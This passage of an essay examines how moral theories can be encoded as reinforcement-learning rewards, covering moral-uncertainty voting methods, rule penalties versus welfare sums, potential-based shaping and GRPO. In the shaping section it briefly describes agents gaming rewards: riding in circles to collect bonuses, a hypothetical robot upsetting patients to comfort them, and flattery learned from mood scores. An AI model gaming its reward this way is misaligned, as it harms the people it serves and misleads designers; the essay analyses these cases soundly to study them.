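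The risk is greater if a model judges its own output. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers had a small language model, Gemma-4 4B, write competing moral arguments from assigned perspectives, such as utilitarianism, and judge them in pairs for quality. They used these judgments as the reward. They also used a logic solver to check that the duties in each dilemma conflicted, so that the model could not earn reward by proposing an easy compromise. The solver could not determine which duty should give way. Training made the model more decisive but also pliable, and the researchers concluded that training can improve consistency without improving moral judgment.

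Designers could avoid a live judge by rewarding agreement with stored labels, as *MoralReason* (2025) partly does, but then the agent is also trained to match any errors in the labels. Labels and judges can also make disputed questions look settled. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues write in *Dropouts in Confidence* that people show considerable uncertainty in moral dilemmas, while language models tend to be overconfident. If people are evenly divided over an act but a judge scores it at 0.95, the agent learns to take it almost without hesitation.

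Choosing a judge by how often it agrees with people doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that current tests of moral competence focus mainly on whether a model's verdicts match human judgments, which may not show whether the model reasons well enough for real use. A judge that has learned which phrases usually accompany wrongdoing could do well on such a test and still approve a harmful act that the agent describes in unusual words.

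### Firm rules and weighed values at AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe training their language models with a mixture of firm limits and considerations to weigh. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out values for Anthropic's Claude models. Most of its guidance concerns factors the model should weigh in reaching holistic judgments, but it also includes some things the model should never do. These *hard constraints* include a ban on providing significant help with a bioweapons attack.

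According to Fortune (2026), the model critiques and revises its own responses during training using the constitution's principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data and rank responses. A ranking alone does not specify the size of a penalty. It could put every response that breaks a hard constraint last, which would resemble a lexical priority, or let great helpfulness outweigh a breach. If a company turned such rankings into a numerical reward with a loss like the one for ETHICS, even an absolute ban would become a finite difference in score.

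OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This worked badly when the intent was unclear. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework might be planning a holiday display or building explosives.

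The newer method evaluates the safety of the model's output instead of sorting users' intentions into two classes. OpenAI describes the aim for GPT-5 as maximizing helpfulness subject to the constraints of its safety policy. This has the form of a constrained decision problem, though a company could pursue the same aim with a fixed penalty, a learned multiplier or a filter. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and that its remaining safety failures were less severe. OpenAI therefore grades breaches by degree, at least when it evaluates its models, even though it describes the safety policy as a constraint.

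## Using both theories in one agent

A designer who finds both utilitarianism and deontology partly convincing may want an agent to take both into account. The simplest compromise is to write a reward for each theory, weight it by the designer's confidence in that theory, and add the two. The result also depends on how the two rewards are scaled relative to each other, which neither theory specifies.

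### The exchange rate

Take the version of the trolley problem in which the agent can save five people by pushing one person to their death. The utilitarian reward is −1 for each death. The deontological reward is −D for pushing and 0 for doing nothing. With equal confidence in the two theories, the summed scores are

Push: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−D) = −0.5 − 0.5D

Do nothing: 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5

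Pushing saves four lives on balance, so an agent equally confident in both theories scores pushing above doing nothing if D is below 4, and below it if D is above 4. D therefore sets how many lives the ban on pushing is worth. At other levels of confidence, the agent pushes only if its confidence in utilitarianism is above D/(D + 4).

| Penalty for pushing (D) | Confidence in utilitarianism needed to push |
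|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 96% |

Deontology often does not provide a value for D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that Kantianism sorts acts into those that satisfy the categorical imperative and those that violate it, and doesn't hold that murder is ten times as wrong as lying. A moderate deontologist might be able to supply a value. For example, if they count lives as a utilitarian does but would push only to save more than a thousand people, they value the ban at a thousand lives. A deontologist who would never push, however many people it saved, cannot name any finite D.

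Even theories that assign numerical values may lack a common unit. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, compares them to national currencies and suspects that any exchange rate between them is arbitrary. In one of his examples, which combines average and total utilitarianism, the average theory has almost no influence on most choices if a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being. In a population of a million, making one person better off by one unit raises the total by 1 and the average by only 0.000001.

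Adding up different people's welfare raises a similar problem. Harsanyi's answer was to imagine how another person would feel, but this has no obvious equivalent for moral theories.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a moral theory their *credence* in it, and a theory's score for an option the option's *choiceworthiness*. The rule of choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted score is *maximizing expected choiceworthiness*. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, write it as a reward:

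R(s, a, s′) = C₁W₁(s, a, s′) + C₂W₂(s, a, s′) + …

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, and Wᵢ is that theory's score for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The result is one ordinary reward, so any standard training method can use it.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the rule in a small grid world. A trolley moves one square per step towards X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley goes down a side track and hits one bystander. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score is −1 for using the switch and 0 for letting the trolley continue.

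Ecoffet and Lehman then multiplied the deontological scores by ten, which does not change what that theory recommends. With five people on the track, the original formula has the agent use the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 20%. After the change, its credence must exceed 71%. The trained agents' choices also shifted strongly. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that designers should use this rule only for theories whose scores are comparable, and they look for other ways to combine the rest.

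A related objection is that a theory can determine what the agent does even when the agent has very little credence in it. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) defines this problem mathematically. If the penalty for pushing is a million and the credence in deontology is only 1%, the agent pushes only if doing so saves a net of more than about 10,100 lives. If the penalty is infinite, any credence above zero is enough to forbid pushing.

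As alternatives, Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest median score, or the highest mean after trimming extreme scores. This protects against a fanatical minority. But with only two theories, the credence-weighted median is the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the other theory has no influence.

### Nash voting

Ecoffet and Lehman start from what they call *proportional say*, the principle that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores. Their first method, *Nash voting*, trains a separate neural network for each theory. Each network learns to vote in whatever way brings about the highest total score on its own theory:

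1. At the start of an episode, every network receives the same voting budget.
2. At each step, each network casts a positive or negative vote on every available action.
3. The program multiplies the votes by the theories' credences, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.
4. It subtracts the size of each network's votes from that network's remaining budget.

The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could get a higher score by changing only its own votes. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten does not change which votes score highest under that theory, so the method does not need a way to convert one theory's scores into another's.

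In the trolley problem with one switch, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether two people were in danger or ten. Each network had only one decision to make, so its best strategy was to spend its whole budget on it, however little was at stake. When each episode contained two trolley problems, and the networks had no advance information about how many people the second would endanger, they learned to save some of their budget if the first endangered few people. The number of people in danger then had some effect on which theory won.

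Nash voting also failed to find compromises. In another version, the agent could push a large man onto the track, use a switch that sent the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The scores were as follows:

| | Push | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | −1 | −2 | −X |
| **Deontological** | −4 | −1 | 0 |

For any X above 2, the switch is second best on both theories, which makes it an obvious compromise. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never selected it, because the network with the higher credence could always get its top-ranked option. The agent sometimes used the switch when the networks were trained without information about which preferences they were voting against. This suggests that tactical voting was part of the reason Nash voting otherwise failed to select the switch.

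Ecoffet and Lehman also struggled to get stable results from Nash voting. They ran each variant only once, and when an experiment was unstable, they published the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium. The exact boundaries between choices are therefore less reliable than the failures to compromise, which have a clear theoretical explanation. Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a network could learn to create situations that force its rivals to use up their budgets, but they did not test this.

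Choosing a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, would avoid tactical voting, but a theory with very little credence could eventually cause irreversible harm. Suppose the best action under a theory with 0.1% credence is to shut down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at every step and can always carry out the shutdown, it is more likely than not to do so within 693 steps.

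### Variance voting

Ecoffet and Lehman's second method, *variance voting*, prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes directly from each theory's scores. It adapts a proposal that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* as the best way to give theories equal influence. For a single choice, the method subtracts the mean from each theory's scores and divides by their standard deviation, which measures their spread. It then multiplies the results by the credence in each theory and adds them up across theories for each option.

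The table applies this to the three-option trolley problem with five people on the main track and equal credences.

| | Push | Use the switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian, normalized** | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 |
| **Deontological, normalized** | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| **Combined score** | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

The switch wins here, and it would win with any credence in utilitarianism between 25% and 75%.

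With only two options, variance normalization always gives a theory's better option +1 and its worse option −1, however far apart the original scores are. In the case of pushing one person to save five, the utilitarian votes are +1 for pushing and −1 for doing nothing, and the deontological votes are the reverse. At equal credence the two options tie at 0. Otherwise, the agent follows the theory with the higher credence, even if pushing would save five million people. As Gustafsson notes, variance normalization with two options is equivalent to stretching every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1.

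Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging each theory's variance over all the states the agent encounters:

score(a) = Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected return under theory i from taking action a in state s, μᵢ(s) is the mean of Qᵢ over the available actions, and σᵢ is the square root of the averaged variance. Because σᵢ is the same in every state, a choice with unusually high stakes for a theory now produces a stronger vote.

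However, the exchange rate then depends on what else the agent encounters. Suppose the agent has equal credence in both theories and faces only the one-switch problem, with two people on the track half the time and ten the other half. With ten people in danger, the utilitarian vote for using the switch outweighs the deontological vote against it by 2.81 to 2. If the accidents instead involve ten and a hundred people, the utilitarian vote in the ten-person case falls to 0.26, and the agent lets the ten people die, even though both theories and the ten-person accident are the same as before.

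Ecoffet and Lehman acknowledge that once the variances settle, variance voting amounts to training on a single reward in which theory i has the weight Cᵢ/σᵢ. The method therefore uses the environment to set the theories' relative weights. In their experiments, the agent trained this way used the switch more readily as X rose, and it found the compromise in the three-option problem. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten made no difference.

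Another weakness of the method is that adding an option neither theory favors can change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the one-switch problem, with a score of −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but often did nothing where it had previously used the switch. The extra option spreads out the utilitarian scores far more than the deontological ones, so the gap between one death and five shrinks after normalization. When this choice is normalized by itself with X = 5, adding the option raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to use the switch from 50% to about 89%.

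Designers could delete options that are worse on every theory, but a third theory that favored doomsday would bring that option back, even with a tiny credence. Nash voting did not have this problem. Ecoffet and Lehman connect the trade-off to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. A deterministic voting rule that doesn't compare the theories' units cannot guarantee all three of the following: it never picks an option that every theory ranks below the same alternative, adding an unchosen option never changes the result, and no single theory always decides. Variance voting gives up the second guarantee. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but do not prove, that Nash voting keeps it but can choose an option that is worse on every theory.

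### Estimating what a compromise will do later

Another problem is that standard Q-learning, when run separately for each theory, estimates each Qᵢ as if the agent would follow that theory from then on, although the agent actually follows the compromise.

In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's environments, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Lying makes no difference to the utilitarian score but lowers the deontological one slightly. With Q-learning, the utilitarian estimate for lying included the lives that pushing would save, so the agent often lied. At the next step, the deontological vote against pushing won, so the agent had lied without saving anyone. This was worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one.

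Their algorithm, *Variance-SARSA*, corrects this by moving each estimate towards

Wᵢ(s, a, s′) + γᵢQᵢ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The agent then lied without pushing only in rare cases, which Ecoffet and Lehman attribute to imperfect training.

Because the variances and the policy depend on each other, training can also cycle between policies without converging. Ecoffet and Lehman construct an example in which choosing either of two actions changes the variances to favor the other action. They did not see this cycling in their trolley experiments, and they suggest that a policy allowed to choose at random would converge.

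### The cost of avoiding comparisons

Gustafsson argues that every method that does not compare theories' units runs into trouble with sequential choices. Suppose someone has equal credence in theories A and B. They are about to learn an argument that will raise their credence in one of the two to 60%, but they do not know which. If their credence in A rises, they will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on A and 1 on B, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If their credence in B rises, the safe option is the same, but the risky option is worth 1 on A and 5 on B.

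A rule that normalizes each choice separately picks the risky option both times, because with two options it always follows the more credible theory. If A is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, so the risky plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The same calculation holds for B. The safe plan is worth 4 on either theory, so the rule picks a plan that is worse on both. The objection doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories, since it compares the plans only within each theory.

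Averaging the variances over both situations avoids the bad plan. The two theories then have the same σ, so the 60% credence in a gain of 1 cannot outweigh the 40% credence in a loss of 3. But this makes the agent's choice depend partly on options it can no longer reach, and Gustafsson thinks such options should not matter.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories lexicographically instead of adding their scores, so a deontological theory in first place would forbid pushing no matter how many lives that would save. This rules out compromise between theories at different ranks. Two theories can share a rank, but disagreements between them then have to be settled some other way.

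Szabo and Modgil (2026) suggest in *Accounting for Context* that the credences may also need to vary with the situation. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. One room contains an unconscious patient and another contains scarce insulin, and the robot can save only one. It calculates that the insulin will save more lives, but because its time and computing power are limited, it fails to foresee that the blockade will soon end. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism when the robot evaluates saving the insulin, but leave it unchanged when the robot evaluates saving the patient.

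Using different credences for different actions can make an agent choose an option that both theories rank lower. Suppose the utilitarian scores are 10 for option A and 9 for option B, and the deontological scores are 2 and 1. If the credence in utilitarianism is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, A gets 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B gets 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5. Szabo and Modgil show that a broad class of methods, including maximizing expected choiceworthiness, can produce this result. They regard it as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. They don't consider it necessarily a flaw.

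That defense is hard to accept in a case like this. Doubt about the insulin's benefits is doubt about facts, and a utilitarian can allow for it by averaging those benefits over the possible lengths of the blockade. Averaging corrects the estimate for the insulin, but it doesn't make utilitarianism less credible for one action than for another.

### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, combine a moral theory with learned human preferences in an agent for autonomous cars. When braking can no longer prevent a collision, the agent chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Its reward is

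R = αR_base + βR_learned + λR_explicit

R_base covers basic safety, and R_learned comes from a model of people's preferences. Their default weights are α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. R_explicit comes from a moral theory, and its weight λ is either 0 or 1. The utilitarian version is a penalty proportional to the number of pedestrians injured. The Kantian version is −100 if the car swerves and injures anyone, and 0 otherwise.

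Mbrice and colleagues describe the Kantian penalty as a ban on deliberately swerving through a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere. But the formula has no term for the car's purpose or for whether hitting the pedestrian helps to save anyone, so it does not capture whether the car uses someone as a means. It also gives the same penalty for hitting one person as for hitting ten, and no penalty for staying on course and hitting twenty.

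They claim that the penalty is large enough to prevent such swerves "under any weighting configuration". This is false for their default settings, in which λ = 0 and the penalty is switched off. The claim is much more plausible when λ = 1. The program limits the learned reward to between −3 and 3, so with β = 0.7 the learned reward can favor swerving by at most 4.2. Even then, the base reward would have to favor swerving by more than about 319 to outweigh the penalty.

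The learned reward alone can still outweigh the penalty if β is above about 16.7. A utilitarian term can also outweigh it if designers switch on both theories together. At 1 point per injury, a swerve would have to spare more than 100 people on balance to be worth the penalty, but at 30 points it would have to spare only four. Mbrice and colleagues do not fix the number of points per injury, so the formula does not determine how much weight each theory gets against the other.

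Mbrice and colleagues tested the theories separately, so their results do not show how an agent would balance the two. They used 200 written scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, each with a single decision. A rulebook determined the correct answers. The utilitarian answer was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, which was to swerve left in 100 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The Kantian answer was always to stay on course, so an agent could get every Kantian answer right while ignoring the scenario. Mbrice and colleagues therefore reasonably treat the Kantian agent's success only as a check that the training program worked.

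Two people with no formal training in ethics supplied the preferences by choosing the more ethical of two courses of action. After two million training steps on these preferences, the utilitarian agent chose the correct action in 42.5% of test scenarios. It never swerved left, although always swerving left would have scored 50% on the full set. When the researchers trained the agent directly on the environment's reward instead of human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

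These two figures are not directly comparable. The higher one is the best point on a training curve. It cannot be a single score on the 40 test scenarios, because each answer there is worth 2.5 percentage points and the figure is not a multiple of 2.5. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the feedback caused most of the problem.

Mbrice and colleagues say the gap arose because the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimizing casualties and the agent learned this preference accurately. But a preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why the agent would swerve right and never left, unless the scenarios happened to differ in that way. They also report that the preference model overfitted to noise in the ratings, which suggests a training failure. They acknowledge that two raters cannot represent people in general.

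## Why one encoding may be easier to learn than the other

In the Ethical Decision Head tests, the Kantian agent had an easier task than the utilitarian one only because of how Mbrice and colleagues wrote the rewards and scenarios. In general, how quickly an agent learns from a reward depends on what the agent and its designers can observe, and on how often the reward differs between actions, how late it arrives, how noisy it is and how much memory it requires.

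### The prisoner's dilemma against a random opponent

Suppose the agent plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, against a player who cooperates or defects at random with equal probability. The agent cannot influence that player's later moves, so it can compare its two options using only the reward for the current round.

Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating earns 6 or 4 (5 on average) and defecting earns 4 or 2 (3 on average), depending on the opponent's move. The table compares this reward with the penalty ξ for defecting on a player who has just cooperated.

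| | Utilitarian sum | Rule penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of cooperating after the other player cooperated | 2 | ξ |
| Advantage of cooperating after the other player defected | 2 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the reward for a given move | 1 | 0 |
| Information needed to compute the reward | Both players' payoffs | The agent's move and the other player's previous move |

A Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at 0 can learn the Kantian rule against defecting on a cooperator from a single violation. Its estimate for defecting on a cooperator drops below 0, while its estimate for cooperating stays at 0, so it then defects on cooperators only when it explores at random. The utilitarian reward takes slightly longer to learn from. If the agent tries each move once and compares the immediate rewards, cooperating earns more three times out of four. The rewards are equal when the agent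 cooperates with a defector and defects on a cooperator.

After the other player has defected, the rule permits both moves, so the rule penalty is 0 for each and training against this opponent cannot teach the agent to prefer one. The rule penalty is therefore quicker to learn from in half of the rounds and gives no signal in the other half. Against a player who always defects, it never gives a signal, whereas the utilitarian reward still favors cooperating by 2, now without noise.

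Simple policy-based methods credit each move with the whole return that follows, so later rounds add noise. With γ = 0.9 and an agent that still chooses at random, the return has a standard deviation of about 3.1 under the utilitarian reward, compared with an advantage of 2 for cooperating. Under the rule penalty, the standard deviation is about 0.89ξ, and the advantage is ξ when the rule applies. Increasing ξ scales both by the same factor, so it doesn't make the signal clearer. As the agent learns to cooperate, it stops incurring penalties and the noise under the rule disappears, but under the utilitarian reward the opponent's moves keep the standard deviation at about 2.3.

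Tit-for-tat responds to the agent's moves, so later penalties can separate the two options that the rule leaves tied, but they favor defecting. Suppose the agent cooperates 95% of the time and defects by accident the other 5%. If it cooperates after tit-for-tat has defected, tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round, and an accidental defection in the round after that incurs the penalty. If the agent defects instead, tit-for-tat defects in the next round, and an accidental defection in the round after that incurs no penalty. With ξ = 5, cooperating therefore has an expected discounted penalty of 0.9² × 0.05 × 5 ≈ 0.2. This would push an agent trained with a policy-based method towards permanent mutual defection, but not one trained with Q-learning, whose updates value later rounds as if the agent always made its best move.

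### Observation and memory

Outside a game, detecting the acts that a rule penalizes may be easier or harder than measuring everyone's welfare, depending on the rule. A single sensor can detect whether a robot has entered a private room. But detecting deception requires knowing what the listener believes and what the speaker intended, so it may be simpler to measure how the listener is doing a week later.

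To learn the full rule, the agent itself must also see the other player's previous move. The utilitarian agent doesn't need this information against the random opponent, because cooperating is better by 2 in every state. With the rule penalty, an agent that can't see the move loses ξ about half of the times it defects and can't detect why. It can still learn never to defect, but it can't learn that the rule permits defecting against a defector.

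Rules about promises also require the agent to remember what it has promised, which multiplies the number of states. A Q-learning agent with a table learns about each state separately, so what it learns about breaking a promise to Ann doesn't carry over to states in which it has also promised something to Bob. Neural networks can generalize across such states, but they may also extend a rule to cases where it doesn't apply.

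A welfare reward doesn't need a record of promises, because Ann's disappointment lowers her welfare whatever caused it. But if she is disappointed only when the agent has promised her something, the agent can't predict her disappointment unless its state includes a record of its promises.

### One welfare sum for many agents

When many agents share one reward for total welfare, each has to work out how much of the total is due to its own actions. This is a form of the *credit assignment* problem. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), describes the problem as largely unsolved.

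Suppose 101 agents each decide whether to contribute to a project, and each contribution adds 2 to total welfare. If the other 100 agents choose at random, their choices give the total a standard deviation of 10. An agent has to try each option about 200 times before the difference of 2 between the average totals is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. With one other agent, two tries of each option are enough. The required number of tries grows in proportion to the number of other agents.

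A *difference reward* removes this noise. It equals the actual total minus what the total would have been if the agent had taken a default action, such as not contributing, and everyone else had acted the same. In the example, the agent gets 2 for contributing and 0 otherwise. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the same actions remain best. Act utilitarianism also compares an act with its alternatives. But outside a simple game, designers need a causal model to calculate the default total.

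Agents that share a reward can also become lazy. According to Wong and colleagues, once one agent has learned a good policy, another may learn to act less because its actions disrupt that policy. For example, if a new care robot's clumsy attempts to help get in an experienced robot's way, total welfare drops whenever the new robot acts, so it may learn to do nothing.

Rewarding each agent for its immediate surroundings can speed up learning, but Wong and colleagues warn that it encourages selfish behavior. A penalty for breaking a rule is just as local but doesn't encourage selfishness, because it depends on how the agent treats others. Even with 101 agents, each receives a penalty only for its own violations. However, these penalties don't reflect harm that arises only from the agents' combined actions, unless the designers have written a rule about it.

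### Bringing delayed welfare forward

An agent usually receives a rule penalty as soon as it breaks the rule, whereas the effects on welfare may come much later. Basic Q-learning passes information about a late reward back only one step each time the agent goes through the sequence, so the agent must go through it at least 30 times before a reward 30 steps away affects the first action's value.

Noise makes delayed effects even harder to learn. Suppose an action adds 10 to welfare 30 steps later. With γ = 0.9, this adds only 0.42 to the return. If welfare at every step also varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of about 2.3. An agent that compares whole returns would need roughly 230 tries of each option before the expected difference in average return is twice its standard error. If the 10 arrived immediately, one try of each would usually be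 enough.

Designers can use *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent until the real ones arrive. But the extra rewards can change which policy is best. In an early experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. Similarly, a robot that receives a bonus for comforting patients might collect more reward by upsetting them first so that it can comfort them.

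The computer scientists Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they give each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

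If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels. This total depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

For example, suppose a health agent vaccinates a patient at step 0, which prevents an illness and adds 10 to welfare at step 3. The designers set each state's potential to the discounted benefit still to come. The potential is 0 before the vaccination, then 8.1, 9 and 10 at the next three steps. The table also shows what happens if they overestimate the benefit and double these potentials.

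| Step | Welfare only | Accurate potential | Potential twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (vaccination) | 0 | 7.29 | 14.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Return with γ = 0.9** | **7.29** | **7.29** | **7.29** |

With an accurate potential, the agent receives the entire discounted benefit as soon as it vaccinates the patient, whereas with the exaggerated one it gets too much at first and loses the excess later. A mistaken potential can therefore slow learning, but it doesn't change what the agent should learn.

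In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent whose initial action values come from the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The potential is in effect a first guess that the agent corrects through experience.

Designers could use potential-based shaping to get some benefit from a flawed measure of welfare. If they train an agent directly on a patient's mood after a visit, the agent may learn to flatter. If they use mood as a potential and the patient's later health as the reward, the agent gets early guidance but gains no lasting advantage from flattery that doesn't improve health. They still have to measure health eventually, and shaping can't correct errors in that measurement.

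Shaping can also make a rule penalty arrive earlier. If the delivery robot's potential drops as soon as it has made more promises than it can keep, the robot receives the penalty when it overpromises instead of when it breaks a promise.

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environments, so designers need to know more about their environment to rule this out. A fixed bonus for every cooperative move, for instance, usually adds a new moral reward instead of only helping the agent learn to earn the original one.

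Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the original guarantee as applying to a single agent. With several learners, the cancellation still leaves each agent's best response to the others unchanged, but shaping may affect which of several stable outcomes they reach, such as whether the players in a stag hunt cooperate. Evidence that shaping speeds up learning is limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that studies reporting such gains typically used grid worlds or other simple systems, and that most successful robotics work has used shaping without this guarantee.

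### Rare violations

Suppose a care robot has an opportunity to commit a serious breach, such as opening a patient's private letters, in one of every 10,000 training episodes on average. The probability that 10,000 episodes include no such opportunity is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To learn from the penalty for a breach, the robot must also commit one. If it does so in 5% of the opportunities, there is a 95% chance that it will never receive the penalty in 10,000 episodes, however large the penalty is.

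Letting a robot learn a serious prohibition by violating it would usually be unacceptable outside a simulation. Designers can start simulated episodes in situations where the agent could break the rule, train the agent on records of other agents' violations, or block the forbidden action with a shield.

Rules have an important advantage when the act is common but the harm is rare. Suppose a delivery robot gains 0.5 in welfare by speeding, but one in 10,000 speeding trips causes an injury that reduces welfare by 10,000. Speeding then lowers welfare by 0.5 per trip on average. A robot that trains on welfare alone has a 37% chance of making 10,000 speeding trips without injuring anyone, and each of those trips makes speeding look beneficial. With a penalty of 5 for speeding, the robot receives a negative reward the first time it speeds. Without the rule, it could learn about the risk only by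 injuring people. But someone has to know about the risk to write the rule. If nobody does, a welfare reward may be the only signal that reveals it.

### Comparing groups of responses

Rare violations cause a further problem in *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a policy-based method for training language models. For each prompt, the model produces a group of responses, and the program gives each one the score

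A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

where R is the response's reward. Training makes responses with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If all the rewards in a group are the same, every score is 0 and the group has no effect.

With a reward of −ξ for a violation and 0 otherwise, a group is useful only if it contains both violations and permitted responses. If 5% of responses are violations, the probability that a group of four contains both is 1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴, or about 19%. The table gives the percentage of useful groups for other violation rates and a larger group.

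| Violation rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

As the model improves, it learns nothing about the rule from a growing share of the computation. Larger groups help, but producing them takes more computation.

The size of the penalty, ξ, also cancels out. If one of four responses breaks the rule, the group mean is −ξ/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.43ξ. The violation gets a score of −1.73 and each of the others gets 0.58, whether ξ is 1 or 1,000. A designer might set a penalty of 1 for a trivial lie and 1,000 for help with a murder, but either one gets the same score when it is the only violation in its group.

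The size of a penalty matters when it is added to other rewards, but increasing it has an unwanted effect. Suppose four responses earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and the most helpful one breaks a rule.

| Response | Score with ξ = 5 | Score with ξ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 1 | −0.17 | 0.55 |
| Helpfulness 2 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Helpfulness 3 | 1.18 | 0.60 |
| Helpfulness 4, breaks the rule | −1.52 | −1.73 |

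Multiplying the penalty by 20 lowers the violation's score only slightly, but it almost eliminates the differences between the permitted responses' scores. Training then encourages the least helpful permitted response nearly as much as the best one. This affects only groups that contain a violation, so it matters most early in training, when violations are common. Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation, which restores the effect of the penalty's size but also lets a very large penalty dominate training.

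A detailed measure of welfare has the opposite problem. It nearly always differs between responses, so almost every group has some effect, but the differences may be due to chance. Suppose four responses all cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each against a separate random opponent. Each earns 6 or 4 depending on its opponent, and the rewards differ in seven out of eight such groups. The division then scales these differences just as it would real ones. The effects on the model cancel out if the four responses are identical, but if their wording varies, training makes the model more likely to use whichever wording happened to be paired with a cooperator.

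### Model-free learning and human moral judgment

The psychologist Cushman (2013) uses reinforcement learning to explain why people consider some acts wrong even when they have good results. He distinguishes two ways of learning. *Model-free* learning, such as Q-learning, stores a value for each action in each situation, based on the rewards that followed it. *Model-based* learning learns what each action leads to and uses this to plan. Cushman proposes that model-free learning produces typically deontological judgments and model-based learning produces typically utilitarian ones.

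A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing it when full, because the action itself has acquired value. Similarly, Cushman suggests, the thought of pushing someone in front of a trolley feels wrong even if it would save five lives, because pushing people has usually had bad results, such as distress or punishment, while flipping a switch has not. In one of his studies, participants performed pretend harmful acts, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the expected outcome probably doesn't explain their stronger aversion.

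Few people have ever shot anyone, so, like artificial agents that rarely commit violations, they have little direct experience from which to learn the value of that action. Cushman answers that people can also learn action values by watching others or through instruction. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds that the model-based system could train the model-free one by simulating outcomes.

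Crockett warns against simply matching deontology to model-free learning and consequentialism to model-based learning. She thinks automatic reactions to expected harm also play a part, for instance by making people stop thinking a plan through when they reach something terrible. If one person dies as a side effect of saving five, people can stop thinking about the death and still count the five saved. If the death is the means of saving the five, stopping there also keeps them from considering the rescue, which could explain why people judge killing more harshly when it is a means.

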